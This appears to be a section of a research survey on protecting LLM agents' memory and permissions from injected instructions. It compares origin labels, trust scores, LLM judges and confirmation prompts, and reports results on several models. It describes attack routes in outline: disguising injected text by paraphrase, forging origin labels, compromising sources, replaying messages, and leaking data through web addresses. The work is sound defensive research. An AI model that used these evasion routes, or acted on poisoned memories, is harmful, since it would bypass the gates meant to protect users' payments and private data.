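Louck wrote the memory system as a formal model with three memory slots, up to two sessions and a two-source rule, and used a program to check every state the model can reach. If the gate relies on a memory's text, or on a derivation record that a disguise can alter, the program finds a route to a forbidden action in which the system stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and then acts on it. A forbidden action is also reachable if memories are not labelled with their origin when they are written. With the labels and the two-source rule, all 3,270 reachable states are safe.

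The check covers only this small model. Louck also used the program to confirm that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one, and argues by hand that this holds for any number of memories and sessions. There is no fully machine-checked proof of the general case yet.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove a related limit that puts a number on the problem. Let p_L be the probability that a system accepts a value when a legitimate source wrote the record containing it, and p_A the probability when an attacker wrote it. For any system that has only the text to go on,

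p_L − p_A ≤ TV

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of everything the system reads when a record is legitimate and when it is forged. It is 0 if legitimate and forged records look identical and 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.3, a system that accepts 90% of legitimate records must accept at least 60% of forged ones. This limit has the same form as Hossain and colleagues' limit for memory rules, which covers only rules based on two features, but it applies to any way of reading the text, including by a better model.

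### Results on eight models

Louck compared five approaches on eight language models from six companies. The lineage defence uses records of which memories derive from which others. The capability defence tracks untrusted data within a session but treats stored memory as clean. All five allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed.

| Defence | Disguised attacks that succeed | Direct attacks that succeed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed without asking |
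|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| Trust score | 68% | 0% | 100% |
| Lineage | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Capability | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| Origin-bound | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trust score stopped every direct attack, but against disguised ones it did no better than having no defence. Part of that failure came from the test's design. The trust-score rule accepted a value if any supporting memory looked harmless or if two memories agreed, so manufactured agreement always passed. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the failure of Louck's capability defence doesn't show that every system of that kind would fail, because Louck's version treats retrieved memory as trusted.

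The origin-bound design's zero attack success rate is also partly a result of the test setup. The test gave every memory a correct label, so a gate that refuses untrusted values would refuse them all. The experiment does show that the program follows its rule and that the rule lets confirmed actions through. No attack succeeded in 192 attempts of each type, but the 95% confidence interval still reaches 2.0%. In a separate test on Mem0, which rewrites memories when it saves them, attack success fell from 50% to zero over 96 episodes. The labels survived because the monitor kept them outside the rewritten text.

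A fairer test of scoring used a language model to rate each memory from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, and the gate blocked memories above a threshold. The test covered three models, with 81 disguised attacks and 27 legitimate actions.

| Blocking threshold | Legitimate actions allowed | Disguised attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 85.2% | 18.5% |
| 50 | 88.9% | 22.2% |
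| 75 | 100% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 55.6% |

The judge stopped every attack only at the setting that also blocked every legitimate action. At the strictest setting that allowed all legitimate actions, 25.9% of attacks succeeded. The judge still had some value, since lowering the threshold from 100 to 75 stopped more than half of the remaining attacks without blocking any legitimate actions in this sample. Louck accepts such filters as an addition to the origin rule. They take about two seconds per judgement, while the origin check takes about a millionth of a second.

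### What the confirmations cost

Louck reports full usefulness, but only for legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed. The system had to ask the user about all the others. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured this burden with an independent implementation of origin-bound memory. Six current models ran a simulated office assistant for 60 sessions, in which outside documents contained genuine facts and planted false ones. In one condition, the model could read the origin labels but nothing enforced them. In another, software outside the model enforced them, and the simulated user wrongly approved one bad request in ten.

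| Model | Attack success: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Tasks done without asking, no attacker: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
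| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Four of the models mostly followed a label they could read, but Llama largely ignored it. An operator who relies on labels alone therefore depends on the model's behaviour, which an update could change.

The 86% figure is the same for every model because of how Motwani designed the tasks. The assistant needed 15 outside facts over 105 requests, and each fact required one exchange with the user the first time an action depended on it. The number of exchanges therefore grows with the number of new outside facts, not the number of requests. A two-source route, which Motwani's rules lacked, would have avoided some of these exchanges where two independent sources were available.

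The cautious models asked more questions when labels were shown but not enforced. The system merged a user's answer with the untrusted note on the same subject, which made the merged entry untrusted, so the model later asked again. With Gemini, 80 of 155 exchanges concerned something the user had already supplied. The enforced version kept trusted and untrusted entries separate.

Confirmation works only if the user rejects bad requests. When the simulated user approved half of them, attack success with Llama rose to 15%. Real users might do worse after many prompts and, unlike Motwani's simulated user, may not know the right answer. The planted texts were also fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by tailoring them to the confirmation prompt.

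### Keeping the user's own words

A rule that grants permission based on what the user said works only if the system can identify the user's words. Coding agents lose this distinction when they compress a long conversation into a summary. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compressions in two products, Claude Code and Codex, and each time the software inserted the model's summary as if it were a message from the user.

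One test of the effect used Progent, a system that works out an agent's permissions from the user's request. The user first gave the landlord's account number, then asked about a notice in which an attacker had stated a different one. After the conversation was compressed into a summary, the user asked to pay the rent. When Progent read the summary, its policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model writing the policy and 59% with another. The policy never allowed that payment when Progent read the user's own messages.

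The proposed remedy attaches a cryptographic code to each user message on arrival and passes the messages unchanged to the permission system. The agent can still work from the summary. The permission system checks each message's code and also checks that the list of messages is complete and in order, because the codes alone would not stop an attacker who can edit a saved session from replaying an old but genuine message or leaving out a cancellation. If either check fails, the system permits nothing.

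When the agent read the summary, attacks succeeded in seven of 40 attacked runs without the gate and in none with it. The number of completed tasks rose from nine to 13, or to 19 when the summary appeared as a tool's output. When the agent read only the user's messages, it completed 26 tasks, compared with 27 before compression. One attack succeeded in that setting, but it had also succeeded before compression.

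The gate protects only what the user has stated. If the user tells the system to pay whatever account the notice gives, the permission depends on the notice, and the limit on judging text applies again until the system can verify who wrote the notice.

### Wrong labels and compromised sources

Under origin-bound authority, attackers have to target a memory's label and the sources that can confirm it, rather than its wording. Louck tested compromised sources on three models. One compromised source could not get an action through the two-source rule, but two independent ones succeeded in 67% of attempts. Requiring three sources reduced that to zero. Two compromised services in the same domain also succeeded in 67% of attempts when the monitor counted them separately, but never when it counted them as one.

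False labels do more damage than missing ones. Xu and colleagues' system treats anything unlabelled as untrusted. When they removed origin information from 20% of records, no attacks succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81.4%. When they forged 10% of confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they labelled 10% of risky actions as safe, 11.2% succeeded.

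PerMIT, a system by Jiang and colleagues, treats every tool output as untrusted and hides it from the main model behind a reference. To use a hidden value, the model needs approval through a gate that displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. Jiang and colleagues prove that only approved values and values the user typed can reach a sensitive tool, and a proof checker has verified the core of the argument for runs of any length. The guarantee assumes that approvals are sound, and the approver may be another language model.

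PerMIT saves the user effort by letting the agent reuse an approved value with the same tool. The approval is not tied to the purpose, time or other details of the action, so an account approved for one payment could later receive another payment of a different amount. Louck's single-use approval prevents this, but the user has to answer approval requests more often.

Louck's gate also does not check answers that trigger no action, so it would not stop the plain false statements that Karunanidhi planted. A person who acts on a wrong answer can do as much harm as an agent that acts on it directly. PerMIT does cover ordinary answers, because it keeps unapproved outside text away from the model that writes them. A false statement would have to be approved before it reached that model.

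### Other designs and their costs

| Design | What it guarantees | What the guarantee depends on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access list before the search | Users retrieve only what they may read | Accurate permissions | Upkeep and duplicated data |
| Cap on untrusted context | Untrusted text fills at most a fixed share of what the model reads | Correct origin labels | May exclude true evidence |
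| Confirmation of irreversible actions | Such an action needs explicit approval | An attentive user | Interruptions |
| Refusal when the score is uncertain | No borderline case passes automatically | Attacks that score near the threshold | More refusals or questions |

The cap is the quota that Karunanidhi proposed but did not build. It would limit how much false memories influence answers that an action gate such as Louck's does not check. Like an action gate, it needs reliable origin labels, because an attacker who obtains a trusted label escapes the cap.

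Confirmation is less of a burden on users if it depends on the stakes. In Xu and colleagues' system, memories from outside sources are enough to justify reading something, but a purchase, a password change or any other action with a lasting effect needs a recorded confirmation from the user. Louck suggests requiring two independent sources for routine, reversible actions and three or more for large payments, permission changes or bulk exports. For the most serious actions, Louck recommends asking the user for fresh approval.

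A gate can also use two thresholds and refer any score between them to a person. In the earlier bell-curve example, it might accept scores of 0.80 or more and refuse those below 0.75. It would then refer 13.6% of genuine inputs and 13.6% of impostors, while automatically accepting only 2.3% of impostors and refusing only 2.3% of genuine inputs. This works well for accidental errors, but it does little against an input that someone has built to score 0.90, or against a reversed instruction that scores higher than a faithful paraphrase, because neither falls between the thresholds.

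Louck tested a stricter lineage defence that refused an action whenever the records of its origin were inconclusive. This cut the success rate of attacks disguised by summarising from 78% to zero, but 74% of attacks echoed by a trusted tool still succeeded because their records looked conclusive. The defence also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

### Where a score gate is enough

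A score is adequate by itself when a wrong decision does little harm, somebody can notice and undo it, and an outsider gains little by causing it. These conditions usually hold when a system ranks memories that the user is already allowed to read, reuses answers about opening hours from a cache that only staff can fill, or chooses which flagged requests a reviewer looks at first. A separate cache for each user offers similar protection to a staff-only cache. In these cases the cost rule for thresholds applies, and an origin check may be a greater burden than the errors it prevents.

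Some actions are riskier than they look. Opening a web page, for example, can send private text to whoever runs the site if the address contains that text. PerMIT therefore requires approval before an untrusted value becomes part of a web address. Xu and colleagues also warn that a series of low-risk actions can add up to serious harm, which their gate doesn't detect because it judges each action separately.

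Saving a memory is easy, but a system can reverse it only if it can later find everything that came from a bad source. Motwani tested this by withdrawing all the hostile documents at the end of each run. Without origin records, 67–93% of the planted items that the agent had saved stayed in memory, compared with none when the system kept those records. The experiment did not count how many genuine memories were also lost. Some may have been, because the system labelled everything noted in one session with the same source.

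### How to test a gate

Testing a gate requires pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect. For a similarity gate, testers can vary meaning and wording separately, as in Frias's corpus. For an origin gate, they can send the same text through a trusted and an untrusted channel, which should change the decision. They can also send a blunt and a polite version of a text through the same channel, which should not change it. Some of the untrusted texts have to be true and necessary for the task, because otherwise a gate that discards everything from outside gets a perfect score.

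People who did not build the gate should write part of the test data, and the builders should finalise their thresholds before seeing it. Frias's second repair performed well on the project's own texts but failed on a separately written set. Motwani lists the home-made workload as a limitation for the same reason.

The attackers in the test should know how the gate works. Against a score, they need to be able to try many wordings and learn from the results. Against an origin rule, better wording gains nothing at the gate itself, so they should concentrate on forged labels, compromised sources, replayed messages and persuasive confirmation prompts. Fei and colleagues also attacked versions of their gate with individual checks removed. Without the completeness check, the gate accepted a list with a missing message in all 76 transcripts, while the full gate rejected every such list. This shows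 that the check stopped an attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

An attack success rate means little unless it is reported with the share of legitimate inputs that the gate refused. In Xu and colleagues' synthetic tests, a gate with no origin information stopped every attack but also blocked every legitimate action. Karunanidhi tested two trained detectors on harmless sentences that contained suspicious-looking words, and both flagged 42.8% of them. If a gate triggers a question instead of a refusal, the results should also include the number of questions per 100 tasks.

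Karunanidhi recommends reporting the share of a system's usefulness that remains under attack, calculated as accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without one. In the main memory test, this share was 35% with no defence and 56% with the stronger trust weights. A full comparison needs four runs, one for each combination of defence or no defence and attack or no attack, because a defence can also reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking.

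All runs should use the same questions so that testers can count the answers that changed. With the weights it shipped with, Aegis answered two more of the 120 questions correctly, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.80). When Karunanidhi marked the true evidence as untrusted, the stronger weights changed the outcome for 98 questions, all for the worse.

A report of zero successful attacks should also state the number of attempts. By the method behind Louck's interval, zero successes in 40 independent attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 8.8%. For gates that rely on approval, we still need to measure how often real people approve a bad request after weeks of good ones. Louck, Motwani, and Xu and colleagues all tested without human users.
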